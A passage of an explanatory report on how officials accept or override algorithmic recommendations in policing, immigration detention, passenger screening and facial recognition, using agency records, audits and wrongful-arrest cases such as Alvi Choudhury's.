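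Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, use the Berlin case to distinguish more broadly between earlier computer systems and an "algocracy". Earlier systems mostly made offices with fixed procedures run more smoothly, while an algocracy automates work that used to depend on professional judgment. The officer who receives the result may have little to review, because the software has already produced the assessment a colleague used to make.

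A forecast often passes through other people before it reaches a patrol. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) spent 31 months studying intelligence officers in the Dutch police, whose job was to explain a learning system's predictions to police managers. At first the officers passed on the predictions. Later they interpreted them, and eventually they replaced some with their own judgments. Neither the officers nor the managers could see how the system had reached its conclusions, and the managers had to rely on the officers. A manager who seems to defer to the system may therefore be following the judgment of the colleague who presents its results.

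Such intermediaries can improve a forecast. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people in five countries in late 2016, most of whom built or managed machine-learning systems in the public sector. The head of one national policing project said that local intelligence officers corrected the crime maps using what they knew about the area. An officer might know, for example, that the local government had just changed all the locks in a building that the system still rated as an easy target for burglars.

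This is an independent check that facial recognition reviewers often lack, because the intelligence officer has information that the software does not. Its quality depends on the individual, though. Another interviewee said that when new districts adopted predictive policing, they sometimes gave this job to people who were not quite qualified. And if the intelligence officer changes a good forecast because it looks wrong, the patrol officer may never know that the original existed.

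Splitting the work between investigators and analysts can also leave nobody able to check the result. For *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, Brandner and Louban (2024) interviewed German police investigators, data analysts and other specialists. Investigators often did not understand how the systems worked, while analysts did not always know enough about the case to see why a result mattered. They had to talk at length to get useful results. Brandner and Louban also found that responsibility was often unclear and that the police did not handle errors well. An investigator may then accept a result because an analyst produced it, while the analyst assumes that the investigator will test it against the evidence.

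### Why officers resist

One of Veale and colleagues' interviewees, who had led a national predictive policing strategy, had seen two groups react differently to similar instructions. Police motorcyclists were delighted to receive a series of high-risk places where they could expect to catch offenders, because this was why they had joined the police. Helicopter pilots were reluctant to follow directions because they were used to deciding where to fly. The software gave the motorcyclists more of the work they valued but took away a decision the pilots considered theirs, so the motorcyclists did not necessarily trust it more.

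This is second-hand testimony from a manager with an interest in the system, but it fits what researchers have seen in the United States. Brayne and Christin (2021) did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court, and found that staff in both resented predictive tools. They feared that they would lose their skills and that managers would use the tools to watch them. Some responded by foot-dragging, using the tools slowly, half-heartedly or not at all. Others practised data obfuscation, making it harder for the system to collect useful information about their work.

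This resistance differs from the algorithm aversion measured in experiments, which comes from doubt about the advice. An officer who fears surveillance has a reason to avoid even a perfectly accurate system, and explaining each recommendation will not remove that reason. A promise not to use the system's records for discipline might reassure the officer, but it would also make it harder to find out who ignores good advice.

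Supervision can therefore lead officers either to follow the system or to avoid it. Where managers control the work closely, as in Berlin, officers have less freedom to depart from a forecast. Where officers can avoid the system unnoticed, the same pressure may drive them to do so. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible places rather than removing it, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account. A force could then record high compliance while its officers choose what data the system receives.

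An in-house developer told Veale and colleagues that users were disappointed with automatic crime maps. The maps saved several days of work, but they looked like the ones analysts had drawn by hand, and users had hoped to learn something new. Officers may also ignore advice that surprises them. A developer in a justice ministry said that staff could end up using a model's output only when it matched their intuition, which is close to what the Dutch police vignette experiment found. If both reactions are common, forecasts are unlikely to change officers' minds.

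### Access, age and blame

Most of these observations come from a few agencies that agreed to let researchers in. Those agencies may be more open than others, or more confident that their methods would withstand scrutiny. The Metropolitan Police refused none of Fussey and Murray's requests to speak to staff, and an outside body paid for the research. South Wales Police funded the evaluation of its own trials. People usually take more care when they are watched, so the researcher's presence is unlikely to have created the presumption to intervene seen in London, which may have been stronger on days when he was absent.

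The systems have also changed since. In the London trials, between 14 and 34 of the 42 alerts were wrong, compared with about one in 208 in the year to September 2025. A team that accepts every alert will now stop far fewer innocent people per alert. But the force also uses the technology much more often, and London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) warns that its use is expanding rapidly without clear legal authority. Detailed fieldwork has not kept up with these changes, and even recent publications can rely on old observations, as the Polish study does.

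The evidence about blame is mostly indirect. Fear of blame for letting a violent offender go would explain the presumption to intervene, but so would excitement, haste or faith in the technology. One officer told colleagues at a briefing that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray heard less of this overconfidence towards the end of the trials, but the presumption to intervene continued, so faith in the technology was probably not the whole explanation.

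Copenhagen is a clearer example of how blame affects checking. Airlines that bring in passengers without valid documents risk a fine and may have to fly them back, so they check documents before boarding, even though this can delay their flights. Nobody faced a comparable penalty for lowering the threshold at the passport gates, because people could not agree on who had lowered it.

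## What agency records show about accepting and overriding machine advice

Agencies' own records show that officials follow machine recommendations at very different rates. A 2014 study found that Spanish police kept the machine's rating in 95% of domestic violence cases, whereas analysts who screen air passengers' booking data in the EU have rejected at least five out of every six matches. These rates alone are not enough to conclude that the Spanish officers defer to their machine while the passenger analysts think for themselves.

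### Why an acceptance rate proves little

Suppose that three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 50 of them, so all three have an acceptance rate of 95%.

| | Good tool, careful reviewers | Good tool, careless reviewers | Poor tool, timid reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 40 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers reject | 36 | 2 | 45 |
| Right recommendations that reviewers reject | 14 | 48 | 5 |
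| Wrong decisions after review | 18 | 86 | 260 |

In the first office, accepting 95% of the advice is about right, and review cuts the number of errors by more than half. The second office uses the same tool, but its reviewers reject one recommendation in 20 more or less at random, which more than doubles the errors. Reviewers in the third office are nearly always right when they reject a recommendation, but they let 255 wrong ones through. Accepting 95% of that tool's advice is negligent however well they choose which recommendations to reject, because 50 rejections can remove at most 50 of the tool's 300 errors.

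If *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch and *d* the share of right ones that they mistakenly reject, then

$$\text{override rate}=(1-a)\,c+a\,d$$

An agency that publishes only its override rate does not reveal any of the three quantities on the right. The agency may not know them either, because forecasts are hard to check. If police protect a woman and nobody attacks her, either the forecast overstated the risk or the protection worked. If an immigration agency detains a man, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for his hearing.

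### Domestic violence ratings in Spain

VioGén is the system Spanish police use to judge how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to suffer it again. Officers ask her a series of questions and enter the answers, and the software rates her risk from none to extreme. The rating determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

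The 95% figure comes from the 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officers can raise the rating by hand if they think the danger is greater. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm auditing group Eticas, gives the same figure and concludes that the police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm.

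That may be true, but officers would also keep most ratings if most ratings were sensible. Officers also supply the answers the software uses to calculate the rating, so an officer who is worried about a woman may already have influenced it. The records would never list this as an override.

Acceptance rates also depend on whether officers may raise a rating, lower it, or both. In the Basque Country, where police use a different tool, officers can raise the risk level but never lower it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*. If officers assessed 100 women under such a rule and thought the rating was too low for five and too high for 15, they could change only the five. The records would show 95% acceptance, although officers disagreed with 20% of the ratings.

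A rule that lets officers raise a risk rating but not lower it is easy to defend, because underestimating the danger can lead to a woman's death, while overestimating it mostly takes up police time. But police time is limited, and raising a rating commits the force to more protection. An overstretched officer may therefore leave a borderline rating unchanged without believing it is right.

Most of the outcome data needed to tell whether officers accept too many low ratings is missing. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works. A killing after a low rating shows that the system can fail badly, but to judge the officers, one would also need to know how often women with low ratings suffered further violence and whether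 the officers had information at the time that pointed to a higher risk.

The 95% figure is also more than a decade old. The Spanish government has since made significant changes to the programme (Spain in English, *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence*, 2025), so officers may now accept more or fewer of its ratings.

### Immigration detention in the United States

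The most detailed records concern the Risk Classification Assessment, which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced in 2012. ICE uses it to help decide whether to detain people while they wait to learn if they will be deported. The software uses database records and an interview to rate a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. At first it could recommend release, detention with possible release on bond (a financial guarantee), or detention without bond. It could also make no recommendation and leave the case to a supervisor. Supervisors make the final decision in every case and must explain in writing why they depart from a recommendation.

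DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of ICE's parent department, covers 228,095 decisions between 30 July 2012 and 31 December 2013. Officials overrode the tool's recommendation in 49,861 of them, or 21.9%. The tool made no recommendation in another 41,971 cases, and excluding these raises the override rate to 26.8%.

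ICE then changed the scoring, and from January to August 2014 officials overrode only 7.6% of decisions. ICE cited this as evidence of improvement. The inspectors replied that ICE was measuring whether the recommendations matched what officers would have decided anyway. It did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release, or how often immigration judges granted bond to people ICE had refused to release. ICE answered that it had not designed the tool to predict judges' rulings, and that some overrides were desirable.

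Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, used freedom of information requests to follow what happened next. They counted 19 changes to the algorithm between 2012 and 2016. The first four rows of the table show how many of the nine possible combinations of danger and flight ratings led to each type of advice from the tool. The other rows, calculated from the paper's totals, show the final decisions in 454,891 cases.

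| | July 2012 to December 2013 | January 2014 to January 2015 | February 2015 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations leading to release | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Left to a supervisor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detention with bond | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Detention without bond | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of people ICE released | 10.4% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Share it detained with bond | 16.4% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Share it detained without bond | 73.2% | 77.8% | 91.5% |

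The share of people detained with bond fell sharply when the tool stopped recommending bond. Koulish and Evans argue that officials also influenced the tool. ICE judged it by how often officials overrode it, so the designers had a reason to match its advice to officials' preferences. A falling override rate could therefore mean that the tool had changed to suit officials, rather than that officials had come to trust it.

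High acceptance of the tool's advice is weak evidence of deference in some cases, because the detention did not depend on what anyone thought of the advice. Congress required detention in about 18% of the cases, whatever the person's risk. Many other people were in expedited removal, a fast-track deportation procedure for which the tool automatically recommended detention without bond.

Koulish and Evans sometimes seem to overlook this. They calculate that from February 2015 the tool left 86,526 decisions to supervisors, and they treat the near-universal detention that followed as the supervisors' choice. Elsewhere they put the supervisors' share at 22.3% of cases, or about 35,700. Most of the difference is probably people in expedited removal, whose ratings alone would have sent their cases to a supervisor. If so, many of the decisions that look like free choices followed a recommendation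 to detain.

Better evidence of what supervisors did without advice comes from people with "special vulnerabilities", such as pregnancy or serious illness, for most of whom the tool made no recommendation. The law did not require detention for 21,674 of them, and ICE still detained 12,321, or 57%. (Koulish and Evans give 45%, but that is a share of all vulnerable people, including those whom ICE had to detain.)

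### Removing the advice to release

In February 2017, after a change of president, officials overrode about 15% of recommendations for people whom the tool rated a low danger to the public. By May they were overriding almost 40%. In June ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, and the override rate quickly dropped. Koulish and Evans conclude that officers had trained the algorithm through their overrides. But the new administration wanted to detain far more people, which could explain both the overrides and the change to the tool.

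Because the change was sudden, Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, could measure how much the advice mattered by comparing decisions shortly before and after 5 June 2017. The comparison is valid only if nothing else relevant changed at the same moment. The share of people whom ICE released, including on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

Hausman reports that before the change, officers overrode the tool's advice well over half the time when it recommended release, but almost never when it recommended detention. The override rate for release advice is higher than the rate Koulish and Evans give, probably because theirs covers all the tool's advice about people it rated a low danger, including some it rated a high flight risk.

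Officers rejected most of the tool's release recommendations, yet releases halved when those recommendations were removed. If officers had been deciding for themselves, the removal should have made no difference. They apparently needed the tool's support to release someone. An observer who saw only the rejection rate might have concluded that the tool had no influence.

Supervisors reinforced the change. Officers became slightly more willing to go against advice to detain, but supervisors then became more likely to overrule them. An override rate based on final decisions would miss this disagreement because it would not count an officer's attempt to release someone if a supervisor overruled it.

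Hausman contrasts ICE with criminal courts, where judges also receive risk scores. In one study he cites, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release defendants and more than half of those to detain them, the reverse of the pattern at ICE. He suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain why they are reluctant to override advice to detain. The tools and the defendants also differed, and the law gives judges more room to release people, so the contrast cannot show how much independence matters.

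### Elections and weekdays

Override rates also changed while the tool stayed the same. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million ICE assessments from 2012 to 2016. Under one version of the algorithm, officers' rate of dissent fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election. It later rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. In one set of 157,732 cases, officers disagreed with low-risk ratings more often on Thursdays and less often on Fridays.

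The mix of people arrested may change with the season or the day of the week, so officers may not account for all of this variation. But Koulish and Calvo also found a shift in the days after the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, which is harder to explain by a change in who was arrested. They suggest that officers came to use recorded disagreements to express their politics. Such an override would be weak evidence of what the officer thought of the case.

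Officers dissent more from low-risk ratings than from high-risk ones, which Koulish and Calvo call a punitive bias. This pattern alone doesn't establish bias, because officers would also behave this way if the tool underestimated the danger some people posed. Establishing bias would require data on what happened to similar people whom ICE released.

HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, an account of a 2024 audit, reports that ICE released 11,754 people against advice to detain them in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about 3% of 339,478 cases. But officers failed to carry out the risk assessment for 43% of the people ICE detained in 2022 and 33% in 2023.

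Workload is a likely reason officers skip the assessment. The 2015 inspection found that the assessment added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview, and that completing it with the required reviews could add several hours to processing. An officer who skips the assessment receives no advice to override. The override records therefore leave out skipped assessments, which may be the most common way officers avoid the machine's advice.

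### Air passengers' booking data

In the EU, airlines send booking details, called *passenger name records*, to a special unit in each country, whose software looks for signs of terrorism or serious crime. Positive matches are not accepted by default, because the EU directive requires staff to review each one individually by non-automated means, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

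The EU's Court of Justice cited the results in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment that limited the scheme. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, attributes the five-out-of-six figure to the European Commission's own assessment.

This figure is a share of matches, not of passengers. Suppose the software flags 6,000 of a million passengers, and analysts reject 5,000 of those matches. The share of passengers flagged is 0.6% before review and 0.1% after.

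EDRi takes the high rejection rate as evidence that automated analysis is unsuitable for finding terrorists and serious criminals. A defender of the scheme could reply that the human check works, since most of the people wrongly flagged never hear from the police. Both arguments assume that the analysts were right. If only 300 of the 6,000 people flagged were of genuine interest, and the analysts kept 270 of them, 730 of the 1,000 people they passed on would still be innocent. The analysts would also have wrongly dismissed 30 people, who would have travelled like everyone else.

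Some matches are also easier to check than others. If the software has confused two people with the same name, an officer can spot the mistake from a different date of birth. A match based on a pattern of travel is harder to check because it is a forecast, like ICE's risk ratings. A single rejection rate for both kinds of match doesn't show how often officers reject each kind.

A newer rate might differ for reasons unrelated to the analysts' skill. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that countries must now give reviewers clear and objective criteria for verifying a match. The judgment also restricted the use of data from flights within the EU. In a 2022 paper from the Council of the EU, some governments said these flights made up about three quarters of their units' workload. Fewer cases would give analysts more time for each one, and the remaining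 cases might be easier or harder to judge.

### Prioritising immigration cases in Britain

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to search its records and suggest what staff might do next. The tool's rules set the conditions for including or excluding cases, and managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities. Staff receive the cases in order of priority and accept or reject each recommendation depending on whether they think the action is appropriate.

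Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials that refer to recommendations about deportation, immigration bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in Britain. Officials reportedly have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Privacy International argues that this pushes them to accept recommendations.

The Home Office told the data protection regulator, the ICO, that IPIC "provides recommendations only" and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them, according to the ICO's decision notice, *Home Office* (2024). The ICO allowed the department to keep its redactions to the tool's rules. Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool in August 2025, Computer Weekly reports.

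The public evidence on IPIC therefore covers its design but not how often staff accept its advice. Even a published acceptance rate would cover only the cases the tool selected. If the tool placed a case far down the list or left it out, staff would have no recommendation to reject, and an applicant who waited months as a result would not appear in the figures.

The lack of targets removes one source of pressure, but officials can still save time by accepting the tool's advice, so Privacy International's point about effort still applies.

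### Effort, workload and blame

A simple model shows how these pressures can change acceptance while leaving beliefs as they were. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a chance *q* that a recommendation is wrong. Following wrong advice would cost the reviewer *L* in trouble at work, and rejecting right advice would cost *M*. Explaining a rejection costs *e* in time and effort. A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble rejects the advice only if

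$$q>\frac{M+e}{L+M}$$

The table gives invented figures for how bad each outcome is for the reviewer, and shows how much doubt the reviewer would need before rejecting the advice. In the last two rows, releasing a dangerous person is three times as bad for the reviewer as detaining a harmless one.

| | *L* | *M* | *e* | Doubt needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no explanation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
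| Equal blame, must explain a rejection | 10 | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| The same rule in a busier office | 10 | 10 | 8 | 90% |
| Advice to release, unequal blame | 30 | 10 | 4 | 35% |
| Advice to detain, unequal blame | 10 | 30 | 4 | 85% |

A reviewer who thinks a recommendation is 60% likely to be wrong would reject it under the first rule and accept it under the second. In the busier office, the same explanation costs more because other cases are waiting. (Workload can also change what reviewers believe, if they have no time to look for reasons to doubt the advice.)

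ICE officers readily overrode advice to release people but almost never overrode advice to detain them. Reviewers would be expected to do this if they were blamed more for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly detaining someone. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers fear public outcry if someone they release commits a crime, and they found that officers disagreed more often with low ratings of danger than with low ratings of flight risk. Fear of blame would explain this difference, since a person who disappears attracts less attention than one who hurts somebody. But the records could look similar if officers simply believed in detention or distrusted the tool's low ratings.

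Supervisors may also override a recommendation to detain someone, even when they agree with it, because they have no bed available. According to the 2015 inspection, ICE had money for 34,000 detention beds while it was tracking more than 1.8 million people.

There is good evidence from street policing that paperwork changes what officers do. Research by Mummolo, cited by Hausman, found that after the New York police began to require more documentation for street stops, officers made fewer stops and a larger share of their searches found contraband. This suggests that officers mainly gave up the stops for which they had the weakest grounds, and that requiring a written reason improves decisions when it applies to the intrusive act. Under the reported IPIC rule, when the tool recommends deporting someone or tightening their bail conditions, officers must instead give a written reason for not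 doing so.

ICE supervisors had to explain their overrides in writing, yet they still rejected most advice to release people, which is a reason not to exaggerate the effect of requiring explanations. Having to write a short explanation probably deters officials with mild doubts much more than those with strong views. The requirement may also demand little in practice, since the 2024 audit found insufficient justification in 71% of the files it sampled.

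Requiring a reason for every decision would make accepting advice take as much effort as overriding it, but staff who handle hundreds of cases would soon have a stock sentence for acceptance too. An agency could learn more by giving a second official the files from a random sample of accepted recommendations, without revealing the machine's advice or the first official's decision. In the three imaginary offices with 95% acceptance, a sample of 200 accepted recommendations would contain on average about one error in the first, eight in the second and 54 in the third. When the machine makes forecasts, the second official can only offer another opinion, so the agency would also have to track what happened to the people concerned.

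## Inspections, audits and wrongful arrests

Police in England and Wales are supposed to treat a match from retrospective facial recognition as a lead and corroborate it before arresting anyone. In March and April 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency to see how they used the technology. Its November announcement of the findings, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match.

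Inspectors wrote that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", in a report quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. RFR is retrospective facial recognition, and *intelligence* here means information that can guide an inquiry but does not prove who committed the crime. Other investigators made too few inquiries before they acted on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the match so heavily that they took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's coverage.

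Investigators who don't know that a match is only a lead can learn this quickly, but those who know it and still skip further inquiries need a different remedy. They may be short of time or already convinced by the picture. During the live trials in London, officers pursued matches that their colleagues doubted, despite a reminder at every briefing. Better training could therefore correct the ignorance that the inspectors found and still leave much of the problem in place.

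Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match. Understanding those limits is a different skill from comparing faces, so this is consistent with the Sydney tests, in which long service made passport officers no better at comparing faces. Less experienced investigators are less likely to know the limits but more likely to request searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* notes.

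Poor search images can cause mistakes before anyone compares two faces. Police auditors found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Staffordshire Police told the journalist Mark Wilding that it had searched with composite images, the modern version of a police artist's sketch. In *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Wilding (2026) reports that one of the academics who developed the composite system said its recognition rates were very poor. An operator who receives candidates from such a search has to compare real faces with a composite rather than a photograph of the suspect.

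In November 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of the national database because the algorithm was producing more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. They lowered it again the same month after forces that wanted more matches objected. According to Wilding, the forces argued that the bias posed little risk because people made the final decision about an arrest. The inspectors' finding that some reviewers do not check matches reliably weakens this argument, since a lower threshold gives reviewers more wrong faces to reject.

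Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who speaks for police chiefs on the national database, replied that work on the recommendations was already under way. She agreed with the inspectors on the rule that investigators must treat a match as a lead and carry out further checks before they act.

### What database users know

The Home Office surveyed users of the Police National Database and published the results alongside the inspection. Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third were wrong or unsure about this.

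These answers seem to conflict with the Home Office's assurance, in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, that every database user receives training. They could both be true if some users took a course before first using the database and have had no refresher since. The Home Office would count those users as trained, but they would recall no recent training when asked. If so, a large share of users either never took in the rule about evidence or forgot it.

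Only 779 people answered the survey, 13% of those eligible, which implies about 6,000 eligible users. About 260 respondents, a third, did not fully know the rule. They would make up about 4% of all users if everyone who did not respond knew the rule, but if none of the non-respondents knew it, the share of users who did not would be above 90%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range much. Respondents may be more interested in facial recognition than their colleagues, which would make the real figure higher than a third. They may also have answered because they were unhappy with their training, in which case the real figure could be lower.

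The "wrong or unsure" category also combines two groups who are likely to behave differently. An unsure officer may ask somebody, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to.

The survey covered people with access to the database, who also get most of the guidance and training. Investigators who receive a match from an operator usually get less, although they decide whether to arrest. A similar survey of investigators might well find more confusion. HMICFRS wants the College of Policing to add guidance on facial recognition to the national training programmes for investigators.

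### Missing audits

Forces must audit 1% of their facial recognition search records. The inspectors used National Police Chiefs' Council figures to check how many had done so.

| Result | Forces in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
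| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The five rows add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so they probably do not overlap. If so, the finding that only two forces audited the right number makes the position look slightly worse than it was, because ten others did more than they had to. The other 31 had not done the audit or could not show that they had. Some of the 22 may have checked their records properly but not sent in the form.

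The nine forces with no auditor, or with an auditor who could not access the database, are harder to excuse. Appointing an auditor with access was the easiest part of the safeguard to put in place, since it required one member of staff and one login.

A force that follows the rule may still learn little from it if it makes few searches. Several forces made fewer than 1,000 searches in the year to March 2026, so 1% gave them at most ten records to read. If investigators act without corroboration after 2% of searches, the chance that ten randomly chosen records include no such case is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. For the two forces that made more than 25,000 searches, the chance of missing the problem entirely would be under 1%. A fixed minimum number of records would give both large and small forces a useful sample.

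The calculation also assumes that the auditor can see what the investigator did after the search. A search record can reveal a blurred photograph or a missing reason for searching, but it would show whether anyone checked an alibi only if somebody had linked the record to the case file. Big Brother Watch complains that forces do not record how they use the technology, so a person could become a suspect without a documented reason. HMICFRS has recommended a review of the audit requirements by the end of June 2027.

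### The data protection regulator's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited facial recognition at five police forces, counting South Wales and Gwent as one. Its auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces generally had a documented legal basis for using the technology and procedures for reporting data breaches, but needed to improve senior oversight, training, record-keeping and checks on accuracy and bias. The forces accepted 93 of the 107 recommendations in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

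Compliance was generally better for live than for retrospective facial recognition. Greater Manchester Police, for example, was rated "reasonable" for its live use but only "limited" for its retrospective use, because it had no policy for searching the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what. The difference may be because live deployments take place in public, beside a marked van and often with campaigners watching, while retrospective searches are done at a desk. Forces seem to have taken more care with live use, even though mistakes there are easier to correct.

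A rule about corroboration can fail even when everyone knows it if their roles are undefined. The operator may assume that the investigator will look for other evidence, while the investigator assumes that the operator has already identified the person in the picture. German investigators and analysts told Brandner and Louban that they were similarly unsure who was responsible.

ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), written after the regulator's earlier audits, argues that forces with poor governance are unlikely to use facial recognition well. That is plausible, but the audits did not test it. They checked whether a force had proper policies, training and records but did not measure how often its reviewers accepted the wrong face, so a force with excellent paperwork could still have careless reviewers.

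### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the Southampton home he shares with his parents. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, where he says he has never been. The fullest account is Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, which draws on documents and interviews. The police did not dispute that they had the wrong man, but they denied that the arrest was unlawful.

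The error depended on a photograph from 2021, when police mistakenly arrested Choudhury, then a student in Portsmouth, after he was attacked on a night out. They released him and took no further action, but kept his picture. A judge had ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they released without charge. In 2021, the official who oversees police use of biometrics found that forces were still keeping most of their custody images indefinitely. The 2026 inspection again found images in the searchable database that police should have deleted under their own rules. If the force had deleted Choudhury's photograph, the software could not have suggested him.

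Thames Valley Police ran the search using camera footage of the burglar, and the software returned Choudhury as a possible match. The visual check should have come next. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no beard, and that they shared little except curly hair. The force does not seem to have defended the resemblance since.

The officers' task may have been harder than this suggests. They were presumably comparing the footage with his custody photograph, taken about five years earlier, when he was roughly 21 and may have looked more like the burglar. That would make the mistake easier to understand, but it is also a reason not to rely on such an old photograph. The investigators could have looked for a recent one before sending anyone to his door.

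Investigators should then have looked for corroboration. Thames Valley Police said in a statement that the arrest was "based on the investigating officers’ own visual assessment" after the facial recognition match. The force did not mention a fingerprint, a phone record, stolen property or any link between Choudhury and Milton Keynes. If there was no such evidence, the arrest was based only on two pictures, which the rule is meant to prevent.

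Officers from a different force, Hampshire, made the arrest. They could see Choudhury's face as it was in 2026, and he offered them evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they still handcuffed him and took him into custody. Officers making an arrest for another force may know little about the case and feel that they have no authority to drop it. A phone call to the investigators might have resolved the matter, but Choudhury waited in a cell until they came to question him.

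By Choudhury's account, officers at the police station laughed when he asked whether the man in the image looked anything like him, and investigators told him they had known he was not the suspect once they compared the footage with his picture. He went home at about two in the morning, after close to ten hours in custody. If he is right, the comparison that freed him took moments and was the same one officers were supposed to make before arresting him.

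Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress. It told Choudhury in writing that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but also that racial profiling had played no part because officers had judged the images for themselves. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because an independent judgment by officers should have stopped a biased match from leading to an arrest. Officers can fail to correct a biased match without being dishonest, since Howard and colleagues found that people accept weaker resemblances once they have read that two faces match.

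An officer also told Choudhury that there was no need to raise his case for "wider organisational learning", because facial recognition was already under review at a strategic level. But people who compare faces at work rarely get the kind of feedback his case provided, and the force could have shown the two pictures to every operator it trains.

Choudhury is claiming damages. The police now have a second, more recent photograph of him from the arrest, and he fears that it will lead to further matches.

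### Thirty-second on the list

South Wales Police paid damages to a black man it had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. The software had ranked him 32nd on its list of candidates, according to Wilding, and he spent 13 hours in custody. The force apologised, saying its service "was not acceptable in this case". The payment and apology are not a court finding about what went wrong, and the published accounts do not explain why anyone chose him.

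The software had scored 31 other people as more similar to the suspect than he was. His selection therefore cannot be explained by the simplest form of automation bias, in which a reviewer accepts whatever the machine puts first. Whoever picked him must have thought he looked more like the suspect than the others did, or had another reason. Incriminating details beside his picture could have swayed the reviewer, as they swayed participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, but nothing published shows that this happened in South Wales.

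Long lists also increase the chance of a false match. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting any one face, a list of eight strangers will produce a false match about 8% of the time and a list of 32 about 27% of the time. The real difference would be smaller, because faces further down should look less like the suspect. Police use long lists to avoid missing a culprit whom the software has ranked low, which can easily happen when the picture is poor. But a match chosen from far down the list depends mostly on one person's judgment, so it needs more corroboration than a match near the top.

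In August 2025 a police representative, quoted in Computer Weekly, said that the technology had never resulted in a wrongful arrest in South Wales. He then discussed false alerts, a term normally used for live facial recognition, so he may have meant only live use. If so, the statement could have been true, but readers could not have known that it excluded retrospective searches.

### Why a line-up does not corroborate a match

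When investigators have a candidate and an eyewitness, they may put the candidate's photograph among several others and ask the witness to choose. The choice seems to be independent evidence because the witness knows nothing about the software, and it can be when detectives identified the suspect without the software. If they suspect a man because his car was near the scene, and he is innocent, he has no particular reason to resemble the burglar. A witness who guesses will then pick him no more often than anyone else in the line-up.

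Facial recognition searches select candidates who resemble the offender, so even an honest witness with a good memory may pick an innocent candidate from a lineup. The witness's choice becomes weaker evidence as the software gets better at finding lookalikes.

The size of the effect depends on how often a witness would pick the suspect if he were guilty and how often if he were innocent:

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{picked})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{picked})}=\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(\text{picked}\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{picked}\mid\text{innocent})}$$

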